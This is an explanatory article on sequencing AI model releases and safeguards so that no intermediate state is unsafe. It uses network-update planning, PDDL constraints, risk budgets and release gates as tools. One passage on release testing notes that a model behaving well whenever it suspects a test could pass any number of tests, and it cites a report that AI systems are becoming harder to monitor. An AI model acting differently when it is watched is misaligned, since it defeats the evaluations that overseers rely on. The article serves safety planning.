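# Ordering AI capability releases and safeguards when some intermediate states are unsafe

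## Why does the order of steps matter if the end point is safe?

An AI developer releasing a new model usually changes several things one after another: what the model can do, who can use it, and which safeguards surround it. The plan can start and end in a safe state and still pass through a dangerous one in between. Finding an order that avoids the danger is a problem in AI safety and governance, and technology policy faces a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a strategy in which societies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying harmful ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Within a single AI product launch, the gap between two steps may last only weeks or hours.

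### One capability, one safeguard

Suppose a model has become good at breaking into computer systems, and a filter blocks requests for attacks. The model is either released to the public or not, and the filter is either running or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Public does not have the model | Safe | Safe |
| Public has the model | Unsafe | Safe |

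The developer starts at the top left and wants to finish at the bottom right. If it changes one thing at a time, it has two routes. Turning on the filter first leads through the top right, where the filter is running but nobody outside can use the model. That wastes some money and harms no one. Releasing the model first leads through the bottom left, where anyone can use an attack tool and nothing blocks them. Both routes consist of the same two steps and end in the same place, so inspecting the end point can't show which one the developer took.

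With one capability and one safeguard that must precede it, half of the possible orders are safe. Two independent pairs make four steps, and 6 of their 24 possible orders put each safeguard before its capability. With three pairs, 90 of 720 orders do. Each further pair halves the share of safe orders, so a random order quickly becomes unlikely to be safe, and planners with long lists of steps use search methods.

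A developer can often avoid the unsafe state by taking both steps at once. A model that ships with its filter already running, for example, is never in the bottom-left state. But this works only when one party controls both steps. Network engineers are familiar with this limit. In *Toward Synthesis of Network Updates*, Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues (2014) note that an operator can change a single switch (a device that forwards traffic) in one step but cannot change several at the same moment.

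Their firewall example has the same structure as the table. A network must let staff traffic through and block everything from guests except web browsing. Under the old settings, an entry switch sends staff traffic to switches 1 and 2, which pass it on, and guest traffic to switch 3, which filters it. The operator wants to use switch 2 for guest traffic instead. The old and new settings both satisfy the policy, but if the operator changes the entry switch first, guest traffic reaches switch 2 while that switch still lets everything through. A correct order is to send all staff traffic to switch 1, wait for packets in transit to leave the network, set switch 2 to filter, and only then send guest traffic there.

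*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on the use of language models to run networks, puts the requirement in one line:

$$\forall t \in [0, T] : \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the network at time $t$, the change runs from time 0 to time $T$, and $\mathcal{I}$ equals 1 when every safety requirement holds. Checking only the end point, $t = T$, leaves all earlier times unchecked.

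### The terms

A *state* is the combination of which capabilities exist, who can use them, and which safeguards work at a given moment. Describing a state requires all three parts, because the same model can be released to different users with different safeguards. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

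A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk of a capability. Examples include the filters on Fable 5, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, monitoring of how people use the model, and patches to outside software that an attacker might otherwise exploit.

An *access tier* is the group that may use a model. The widest tier is anyone who downloads the weights, and the narrowest is the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers in between for security professionals. Individuals can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access, for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

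The same programme has a *precedence constraint*, a rule that one step must be complete before another may begin. An approved customer's workspace stays inactive until it meets its tier's security requirements. For Red Team Access, one requirement is turning off API keys, the passwords that let programs call the model.

An *unsafe state* is one whose risk of severe harm exceeds a stated limit, however briefly the state lasts. People who choose different limits will mark different states in the table as unsafe. On most views, having Claude Mythos Preview on open sale without filters would have been an unsafe state, since Anthropic described the model in April 2026 as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. A *safe sequence* is an order of steps from start to goal that never enters an unsafe state. In the two-by-two case, it is "filter, then release".

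### Three ways into danger

The table shows a capability arriving before its safeguard. A developer can let this happen knowingly, because of pressure to ship, or without noticing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is broadly available, including to malicious users. In that case, the developer has moved straight to the bottom-left cell of the table while believing the release is harmless.

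Work on a safeguard can also create danger. To fix a software flaw, people have to learn about it, and until users install the fix, attackers can use that knowledge against them. This risk arose in the autumn of 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to figures reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

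One of the flaws had come up in a 2024 audit. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) recounts that the engineers knew of no way to turn it into a full takeover and disagreed about the remedy, partly because some fixes would have forced changes on many outside extensions. Work stalled and restarted over months until a review by AI companies made it urgent. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the reporters' advisory opened on August 27, the fix eventually touched 390 files, and word leaked in several places at once on October 20. PHP published the patches on October 21, a day earlier than planned. The flaw was years old, but during those eight weeks more people learned how to exploit it.

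It is less clear whether attackers got in before the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, before the leak, and mass activity to shortly after the patches came out. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejects the reports of early exploitation that one company cited to justify shipping fixes early. A published patch shows attackers where to look, which helps explain the rush after release. Attacks began about 90 minutes after the publishing system WordPress issued an emergency fix in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

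The remaining source of danger is that one actor may be ready while others are not, as in that dispute. Chainguard, a software security company, had its fixes ready and shipped them before the agreed date. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the foundation's complaint. From Chainguard's perspective the order was right, because its customers had the safeguard before the public had the details. But the early fix added to the risk for everyone still waiting for a patch, because it was another clue to the flaw. The same step can lead to a safe state for one group and an unsafe state for another, which is a reason to define states over everyone they affect and not just one company's customers. The problem is wider with AI models, because one developer's filters do nothing about a rival's equally capable model that has no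 filters.

### Why not build every safeguard first?

Even if the filter-first route is safe, a developer cannot put all safeguards before any capability, because people can develop or test some of them only by using a model.

A developer can only partly test filters in-house, because its own testers will not think of everything that customers ask for, and a filter that blocks too much is also a failure. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would stay with selected organisations, and that the company would refine new safeguards on a less risky model first. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed about a week later. Anthropic had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, and released it with automatic blocking of high-risk requests. It said that lessons from real use would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class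 models. In October the company was still warning approved security professionals that filters might block some of their permitted work while it refined them. Testing on a weaker model also has limits, because a filter that does well on Opus 4.7 can still miss an attack that only a stronger model makes possible.

Patches to other people's software are harder to sequence because the capability helps to produce the safeguard. Before announcing Glasswing, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. If a planner requires both "patches before the model" and "the model before patches", no order will work.

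A safe order becomes possible if the step "release the model" is split into releasing it to defenders (D) and then to everyone (E). If P is the patching step, D must come before P, and P before E. Of the six ways to order these three steps, only D, P, E satisfies both constraints. Noyes and colleagues describe a network where splitting steps also helps. Its switches form a ring, and the operator wants to reverse the direction of traffic. Changing whole switches one at a time always creates a loop, whichever comes first, but moving the traffic for each destination separately makes a safe order possible.

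Splitting the step does not by itself make D safe. D, the state in which only defenders have the model, is safe if the defenders keep the model to themselves and handle what they find carefully. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, and something could leak from any of them. For unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

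A release in steps like these is called a *staged release*. The developer gives the model to successively larger groups, or releases successively stronger versions, and decides between stages how to proceed. A *defender-first window* is the period when only selected defenders have the model.

Many developers also write constraints on order into a *frontier safety policy*, a published set of rules that require stronger safeguards to be in place when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

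A developer that can stop between stages can learn more before deciding whether to continue. The benefit of keeping a choice open in this way is called the *option value of delay*. For example, a developer that keeps its model weights private this month can still publish them next month, but it cannot get them back once they are published. This matters most when next month's tests might change the developer's decision.

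### Which order, and how long to wait

People arguing about AI releases often confuse the order of the steps with the time between them. "Patch before publishing the details" specifies an order but no date. Setting a date, as in "wait six months", is little use if nobody builds the safeguard in the meantime.

The model of network updates by Noyes and colleagues has separate commands for updating a switch and for waiting. The *wait* command holds back the next update until packets already in the network have left it. In the firewall example, the right updates in the right order can still break the policy if the operator skips the wait. Waiting makes sense only if every packet is sure to leave within a limited number of steps. Software patches don't meet that condition. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire notes, and some owners will never update. Waiting until everyone has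 installed a patch could mean waiting forever, so somebody has to choose a cut-off and accept the remaining risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the timing problem by comparing $\tau_{\rm AI}$, the usual interval between important capability changes reaching deployment, with $\tau_{\rm response}$, the time needed to assess such a change and respond adequately. Problems can arise when $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$. Safeguards may still be adequate in that case, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may hold back the release.

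Holding back each capability until its safeguard is ready can lead to growing delays. Suppose a developer has a new capability ready every two months, and its safety team needs three months to prepare the safeguard for each, one at a time. The first capability is ready in month 2 and its safeguard in month 5. The second is ready in month 4, but the team is busy until month 5 and finishes its safeguard in month 8. If the developer always waits, no state along the way is unsafe, but the delay grows from three months to four, then five, and reaches a year by the tenth capability. Unless the developer accepts an ever longer queue, speeds up the safety work, or slows the arrival of new capabilities, it will sooner or later be tempted to release a capability before its safeguard is ready.

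In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for limiting how fast models improve so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he distinguished steering in the right direction from slowing down enough to do it safely, and asked for both.

Even when the steps are in the right order, delay can increase the total risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that each further year of AI safety research removes less risk than the one before, while the chance that some other dangerous technology appears adds risk every year. Once the risk added each year exceeds the risk removed, further delay raises the total.

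## How can a planner find a sequence that never enters an unsafe state?

A planner who knows which states are unsafe can draw the problem as a map. Each state is a point on the map, and each step is an arrow from one point to another. Finding a safe sequence then takes five operations:

1. List the states.
2. Delete the unsafe ones.
3. Draw an arrow for every step that leads from one remaining state to another.
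4. Work backwards from the goal and delete the *dead ends*, states that are safe now but from which no safe sequence reaches the goal.
5. Search the rest of the map for the cheapest path from start to goal.

Mapping states takes far less work than checking every order. A developer can arrange 20 steps in about 2.4 billion billion ways, but at any moment each step is either finished or unfinished, so there are only about a million states.

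### A release with five steps

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws, and wants to end with the model on public sale and every safeguard in place. It has five steps to take:

- W: secure the model's weights against theft
- A1: give vetted organisations access
- M: finish the misuse filters
- P: patch the flaws in outside software
- A2: give the public access

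Vetted organisations always get access before the public does, which halves the number of possible orders for the five steps from 120 to 60. Each step is either finished or unfinished, so there are 32 combinations, but the rule excludes the eight in which the public has access and vetted organisations do not, leaving 24 states.

The first safety rule is that the weights must be secure before anyone outside has access. The second is that the filters and the patches must both be complete before the public has access. These rules make 11 of the 24 states unsafe. In four of them, vetted organisations are using a model whose weights are not secure. In the other seven, the public has access while at least one safeguard is missing. Removing the unsafe states leaves 13 on the map: eight with no outside access, four with vetted access only, and the goal, which is public access with all three safeguards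 in place.

The planner counts the safe orders by writing 1 at the goal and working backwards, giving each earlier state the sum of the numbers at the states its arrows lead to. The start gets 12, so there are 12 safe orders. Six begin with W, three with M and three with P.

If every step cost the same whenever the developer took it, all 12 orders would tie. But a safeguard may be cheaper to build once vetted users are helping. Suppose, with invented costs, that the filters cost 6 units before vetted access and 3 after it, and the patches cost 10 before and 4 after. Securing the weights costs 5, and opening each access tier costs 1. The cheapest way to finish from any state $s$ is then

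$$V(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + V(s') \right]$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking step $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $V$ is 0 at the goal. Only arrows that remain on the map count. With W and A1 finished, the rest costs 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Adding 1 for A1 and 5 for W gives 14 from the start. Beginning with the filters costs at least 17, and beginning with the patches at least 20. The cheapest plan therefore opens vetted access as soon as the weights are secure, although no rule requires it to.

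If the developer cannot complete M or P until someone outside has the model, only two safe orders remain: W, A1, M, P, A2 and W, A1, P, M, A2. If there is also no vetted tier, the developer has no safe step left after securing its weights.

| Version of the problem | States the developer may enter | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 24 | 60 |
| W before A1; M and P before A2 | 13 | 12 |
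| The same rules, and M and P need outside access first | 7 | 2 |
| The same rules and needs, but no vetted tier | 2 | 0 |

Adding a middle tier creates a safe order where none existed, even though it adds a step. But if the partners are likely to leak the model, the planner must delete every state with vetted access and incomplete safeguards, which again leaves no safe order. The developer might then try a smaller tier, such as a few outside researchers working on its premises, and use that stage to build enough protection to make the larger tier safe. The planner needs evidence of how well real vetted-access programmes contain a model, because planning alone can't determine this.

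### Dead ends

In the five-step example, the developer can take any safe step at each point and will get stuck only if no safe order exists. This works because each rule only requires certain steps to be finished before a given step can be taken, and finishing one step never rules out another. The same is true of any plan with rules like these. If one step can rule out another, a developer can get stuck even when a safe order exists.

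For example, suppose the developer can also close the vetted tier, and that partners who have been sent away will not return. If the developer closes the tier before M and P are complete, it can never complete them and so cannot reach the goal, even though closing the tier lowers the immediate risk by reducing the number of people who have the model. Working backwards from the goal, the planner finds that no arrow leads on from that state and deletes it. The planner thereby learns that the filters and patches must be finished before the tier closes, a precedence constraint that nobody had written down.

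Engineers who control robots and other moving systems use the same idea. In a *reach-avoid problem*, a controller must bring a system to a target while keeping it out of a set of failure states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the reach-avoid set as all the states from which some choice of controls achieves both, so a dead end is a safe state outside that set.

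A related concept is the *viability kernel*, from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's work on systems under constraints. It contains every state from which a controller can avoid failure forever, whether or not the system ever reaches a target. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes it by starting with every state that has at least one action that avoids immediate failure. It then removes any action that leads outside the current set, removes any state with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

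If doing nothing is always safe, a developer with no vetted tier is inside the viability kernel because it can keep its model private forever, but outside the reach-avoid set because it can never release the model safely. A planner who removed only the states from which failure is unavoidable would keep this starting state and might think the plan was sound.

However, doing nothing can be unsafe. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake beside farmland, where the lake must not be overloaded with nutrients and farming must remain sustainable. In some states, both conditions hold today, but even the most severe control cannot prevent one from being broken later. The same could happen with AI if a rival were about to release a similar model while outside software remained unpatched.

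### Writing the rules for a computer

Planning programs usually read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its precondition and effect. Wang, Zhang and Mahajan (2026), in *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching*, use it to plan large changes to computer networks. They allow an update only if it has not yet been applied and the current state is safe. If the search enters an unsafe state, no action is available there, so the program backs up and tries another route. Because the check comes before each action, the final state needs a separate safety check.

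An extension of the language, PDDL3, can also express rules about the whole course of a plan. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced both strong constraints, which a plan must satisfy, and soft ones, which make one plan better than another. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) gives exact definitions for a plan that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$:

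$$\mathsf{Always}(\phi): \ \phi \text{ holds in every } s_i$$

$$\mathsf{SometimeBefore}(\phi, \psi): \ \text{if } \phi \text{ holds in } s_i, \text{ then } \psi \text{ holds in some } s_j \text{ with } j < i$$

A developer could write its filter rule either way. Under $\mathsf{Always}(A2 \rightarrow M)$, the filters must be working whenever the public has access. Under $\mathsf{SometimeBefore}(A2, M)$, the filters must have been working at some point before the public got access. Switching the filters off just before release breaks only the first rule, while releasing the model and filters at the same instant breaks only the second. A safety policy that requires a safeguard "before deployment" can have the same gap as $\mathsf{SometimeBefore}$ unless it also requires the safeguard to keep working.

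Soft constraints let the planner express preferences without weakening the safety rules. Wang and colleagues add a penalty, 100 units in their example, each time a plan violates a preferred order, and search for the plan with the lowest total cost. A plan still cannot pass through an unsafe state, even if that would lower its total cost, because the search cannot continue from one.

A developer in a hurry will also want to know which steps can run at the same time. Wang and colleagues put updates in the same round only if they can safely finish in any order. Most earlier planners that allow parallel steps accept a group if at least one order is safe. Such a planner might group W and A1 because W followed by A1 is safe, but if access opened before the security work was finished, outsiders would be using a model with unsecured weights. Under the stricter test, and with M and P needing vetted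 access, the fastest plan takes four rounds: W, then A1, then M and P together, then A2.

The method has already helped with changes that people had failed to plan well. At a large provider of online content, experienced operators spent a month planning how to change the connections among four routers. Their first plan sent some traffic on a detour, and their revised plan did too, though for less of the changeover. Smoothie, the program that Wang and colleagues built, found an order that avoided the detour. The operators valued the plan but noticed that it would temporarily reduce the number of equivalent paths, a drawback that nobody had told the program to avoid. Adding a preference against this reduction did not change the plan, because the preference conflicted with a safety rule.

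In tests on 87 network layouts, Smoothie finished most planning tasks in under an hour and grouped up to thousands of updates into three rounds or fewer. Many of the updates did not affect safety. In three of the five kinds of change, every intermediate state was safe, so the updates could be made in any order. In one network that did need planning, only five updates affected safety. A developer might likewise find that only a few of the many tasks in a launch need a strict order. Wang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, as the planner. It usually found a safe order on the first attempt, but it often needed more attempts to find the cheapest or fastest plans and could not guarantee that it had found them.

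### When no order works

Sometimes the search proves that no safe order exists. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network in which one switch blocks remote logins by untrusted users and another lets trusted traffic pass freely. The operator wants to swap the two switches' roles. Reconfiguring the blocking switch first lets untrusted logins through, and reconfiguring the open switch first blocks trusted users. Redirecting the traffic first sends untrusted users to a switch that doesn't yet check them.

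Their remedy is to keep both configurations in the network at once. The operator first loads the new rules onto the inner switches, where they apply only to packets stamped with a new version number. No packet carries that number yet, so nothing changes. Then the switches at the edge of the network start stamping incoming packets with it. Each packet follows either the old rules or the new rules all the way. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that if a property of packets' paths holds under both the old and the new configuration, it also holds throughout the change. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The method requires extra memory, since switches must temporarily store two sets of rules.

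An AI developer does something similar when it moves customers one group at a time from an old model with its filters to a new model with new filters, so that every customer has a complete package. But the theorem is about each packet's path, and a network can be safe in that sense if every packet is. Giving every AI customer a consistent package does not make the overall state safe, because one customer who steals the weights or builds an attack tool can harm people who have never used the model.

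Another remedy is to pass through an intermediate state that belongs to neither the old arrangement nor the new one. *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (Foerster, Schmid and Vissicchio, 2016) describes "helper rules", which divert traffic temporarily and are then removed. Wang and colleagues give a case in which operators must temporarily remove some fixed routes that are present both before and after the change. Vetted access provides such an intermediate state in the five-step example.

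Such detours are often necessary in networks. Foerster and colleagues report simulations of realistic changes in which every packet had to follow entirely old or entirely new rules. Reordering the updates could rarely complete the change, but it could safely update many of the switches. Combining ordering with a few temporary rules worked better. In one example from their survey, the version-number method needs four extra rules, while the mixed method needs one.

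Spare capacity can guarantee a safe sequence. Hong and colleagues proved this in 2013 for SWAN, a system that moves traffic between network links, and the survey sets out their result. If every link has a fraction $s$ of its capacity free, the operator can move all the traffic without overloading any link in at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{s} \right\rceil - 1$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Traffic fills at most $1 - s$ of a link, and the operator moves an amount equal to $s$ at a time. Even if the new traffic arrives before the old traffic leaves, the spare capacity can absorb it. With 10% free, nine steps are enough, and with a third free, two are. With nothing free, there may be no safe sequence at all. SWAN can create room by temporarily slowing less important traffic.

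The nearest equivalent in AI is a *safety margin*, the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it believes dangerous. A narrower margin requires more and smaller steps, with a check after each. But the SWAN guarantee depends on traffic that the operator can measure and divide. A developer can divide access fairly finely by admitting a few hundred customers at a time, but it can't divide the risk of releasing a model's weights by publishing a tenth of them. Even in networks, the problem becomes much harder when traffic flows can't be divided.

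### How hard the search can get

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed answer is quick to check but the problem is as hard as any other with that property. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. Several network-update problems are at least this hard, including deciding whether there is an order of updates that keeps traffic free of loops and always sends it through a security checkpoint.

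Finding a safe order can be easy even when finding a fast one is hard. For traffic to a single destination, a loop-free order for updating routers always exists, and the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of routers. Foerster and colleagues describe cases where updating as many routers as possible in each round leads to a very long schedule, even though a handful of rounds would have been enough.

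Foerster (2026) settled one of the smallest open cases in *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees*. Each router switches once to a new route, and the routers in a round may finish in any order. Deciding whether two rounds are enough is NP-complete, even when a safe three-round plan is already known. The proof converts each logic puzzle into a network that needs two rounds if the puzzle has a solution and three if it doesn't. An AI developer may face a similar choice between using a slower plan that it knows is safe and searching for a faster one that may not exist.

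Problems become harder still when steps can be undone and repeated. A plan that takes each of $n$ steps once has length $n$, so anyone who can tell whether a state is safe can check the plan quickly. But when a planner can go back and forth, even the shortest safe sequence may be far too long to write down. Such problems are often PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

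In one example, a player moves tokens, one at a time, on a diagram of points and lines. Two points joined by a line may never both hold tokens. The player must get from one permitted arrangement to another. *The Complexity of Change* (2013) gives a theorem by Ito and colleagues that deciding whether the player can succeed is PSPACE-complete, even if no lines cross and no point has more than three lines.

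For many such puzzles, even finding a sequence that comes close to the best one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any PSPACE problem. *On Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2023) and *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) proved this independently. In *Optimal PSPACE-hardness of Approximating q-CSP Reconfiguration*, Hirahara and Ohsaka (2026) found the exact threshold at which the difficulty begins for a broad family of puzzles. When each rule involves two variables, it is PSPACE-hard to distinguish a puzzle with a perfectly safe sequence from one in which every sequence at some point breaks almost half the rules. A fast method exists for keeping slightly less than half the rules at all times. With $q$ variables in each rule, the threshold fraction of rules kept is $1/2^{q-1}$, which is a quarter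 for three variables and an eighth for four. These easier approximations would be little help in a safety plan, because they may break more than half the safety rules at some point.

These results apply to the worst cases of large problems. An AI release with 20 important steps has about a million states, which an ordinary computer can search. If the only rules are that some steps must come before others, the planner can find a safe order without listing every state. The harder task for an AI developer is correctly identifying which states are unsafe.

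### Where the map fails for AI

Wang and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite, that every action has a known result, and that nothing changes unless the planner acts. They also have a simulator that works out where traffic will go in each state. AI developers have no comparable tool for calculating the risk of a combination of model, users and safeguards.

A planner can delete only the states it has described. In the five-step example, the map leaves out any ability that nobody has tested for, so a route that looks safe may pass through an unsafe state. Even for known abilities, the boundary between safe and unsafe is uncertain.

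The map also treats two states as identical if the same steps are complete, whatever order they were done in. This is often reasonable for a network, because a loop stops once the correct rules are in place. But if an AI developer releases a model a month before the patches are ready, attackers may break into systems in the meantime and leave themselves a way back in. Once the patches are done, the completed steps are the same as in a careful release, even though attackers may still have access. To capture this, the planner needs another variable, such as "attackers already have a foothold", and each yes-or-no variable like this doubles the number of states.

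Other actors can change the developer's state without its consent. *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* (Aubin, 1987) distinguishes problems where at least one path must reach the target safely from problems where every path must. A planner who controls all the steps needs only one safe path. If a rival may act at any time, the planner must also delete any state from which the rival's move could lead to an unsafe one. Suppose a rival could release an equally capable model tomorrow, and that this would be unsafe until outside software is patched. The planner must then delete every state without P, including the start. No safe sequence remains, and the developer can only try to shorten the period of exposure or make the rival's move less likely.

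Safeguards can also stop working without anyone deciding to remove them. Users find ways round filters, and patched software acquires new flaws. If M can fail while the public has access, the goal is one step from an unsafe state, and a strict planner would delete the goal itself. A more useful approach is to estimate the chance that the filters fail in a given period, include it in the state's risk, and compare the total with the stated limit. The developer must then keep repairing its safeguards after release, so it needs a goal inside the viability kernel, where it can keep the risk below the limit.

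## What if nobody knows exactly which states are unsafe?

A planner who can only estimate danger has to decide how much total risk to accept across the plan, because almost any state in which outsiders use a powerful model has some chance of leading to severe harm.

In the five-step example, the cheapest plan opened vetted access early and used the partners' help to build the filters and patches. Now suppose that each of those two jobs, if the developer does it while partners have the model, brings a 1% chance of a harmful leak. The best plan then depends on how much risk the developer will accept. (W secures the weights, M and P are the filters and patches, and A1 and A2 open vetted and public access.)

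| Highest acceptable chance of a leak | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | W, A1, M, P, A2 | 14 |
| 1% | W, M, A1, P, A2 | 17 |
| 0% | W, M, P, A1, A2 | 23 |

Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% costs 3 units, and removing the last 1% costs 6.

### Limits on averages and limits on chances

In a *Markov decision process*, each action leads to one of several next states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds limits. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describes a controller that keeps one kind of cost as low as possible while holding other kinds below set levels:

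$$\min_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t d(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le D$$

Here $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, and $E_\pi$ is the average over the possible outcomes under that rule. The developer wants to minimise $c$, which might be money or delay, and to limit $d$, which might be harm. $D$ is the most $d$ the developer will accept.

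Limits on averages can lead to odd choices. If the acceptable chance of a leak in the example were 1.5%, the cheapest solution would be to choose randomly between the 14-unit plan and the 17-unit plan, with roughly equal odds. An average can also hide the risk of a disaster, since a guaranteed loss of one unit and a 1% chance of losing 100 units have the same average.

A *chance constraint* limits how likely the plan is to go wrong at all:

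$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \le T) \le \delta$$

The probability of entering an unsafe state by the end of the plan, $T$, must be at most $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the strict rule of a safe sequence. Under this limit, every breach counts the same, whether it harms ten people or ten million, so a developer may want limits of both kinds.

Either way, the planner needs the probabilities. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2023) presents algorithms for a decision-maker that learns by acting repeatedly while keeping its average costs under set thresholds. That works when mistakes are frequent and do little harm. An AI developer makes only a few major releases a year, and it can't cause catastrophes to learn how likely they are.

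### A release gate

What a developer can do is test each model and release only those that pass. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, meaning that releasing them with the planned safeguards would be unsafe. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
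| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%. The test cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was. But more than half of the flagged models are safe, so managers will often hear, correctly, that an alarm was false, and may start to overrule the alarms.

The 2.4% also depends on the share of models reaching the gate that are dangerous. If progress raises that share from 10% to 30%, the same test lets through 60 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so 8.7% of the models that pass are dangerous. The gate can therefore become inadequate even if the test stays the same.

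Now suppose the developer releases five models that have passed, each with a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one dangerous release is

$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^5 \approx 11.5\%$$

Limiting the risk of each release does not limit the risk of the whole path. After 20 releases, the total risk is about 39%, even though a developer with a limit of 3% per release would have followed its rule every time.

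Independence is a strong assumption, because successive models share training methods and the same testers may miss the same problem each time. In the extreme case, the five models are either all dangerous or all safe. The chance of at least one dangerous release is then only 2.4%, but any such failure means five dangerous releases. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.12, the same as under independence.

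### Risk budgets

A *risk budget* fixes the total first and divides it among the steps. If step $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being unsafe, the developer requires

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \le \delta$$

The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed this sum, even if the steps are not independent. With a budget of 5% for five releases, each could have 1%. To meet that limit at the gate above, the test would have to catch 92% of dangerous models instead of 80%. A developer could also divide the budget unequally, allowing 0.5% for each of four minor updates and 3% for a major new model. The existing test would meet the 3% limit. But the developer must not start a new budget after every release that goes well, because the budget would then limit only the risk per step.

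Adding a second test is another way to stay within the budget. If it is as good as the first and its errors are unrelated, only 4 of the 20 dangerous models pass both, along with 729 safe ones. The risk per release falls to about 0.5%, but the developer wrongly holds back 81 more safe models. The improvement disappears if both tests fail for the same reason. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass any number of them. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

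How large should the total be? *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes thresholds stated as yearly probabilities. A company that required one level of safeguards at a risk of 0.01% a year would require the level below it at a hundredth of that risk, or one in a million. These thresholds apply to risk before safeguards, so they determine which safeguards a model needs but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

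Nobody can measure probabilities this small for AI. Even in the release example, the developer would also need to know how often a dangerous release leads to catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could not make confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons. It instead used a qualitative standard, which was to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. A developer can still use a risk budget to compare plans and notice that small risks are adding up, but not to prove that a plan is safe.

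### How wide should a safety margin be?

A developer that can't reliably quantify the risk can act before the model reaches the capability level the developer believes is dangerous. The size of the safety margin then depends on how much the model can improve before the safeguard is ready.

Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities rises by two points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs four months to build the safeguard. In the worst case, the score passes the level for action just after a test. Three months go by before the next test reveals it, and four more while the developer builds the safeguard. The score has risen by 14 points, so if the danger begins at 80, the developer must act at 66. In general,

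$$m = g \, (T + B)$$

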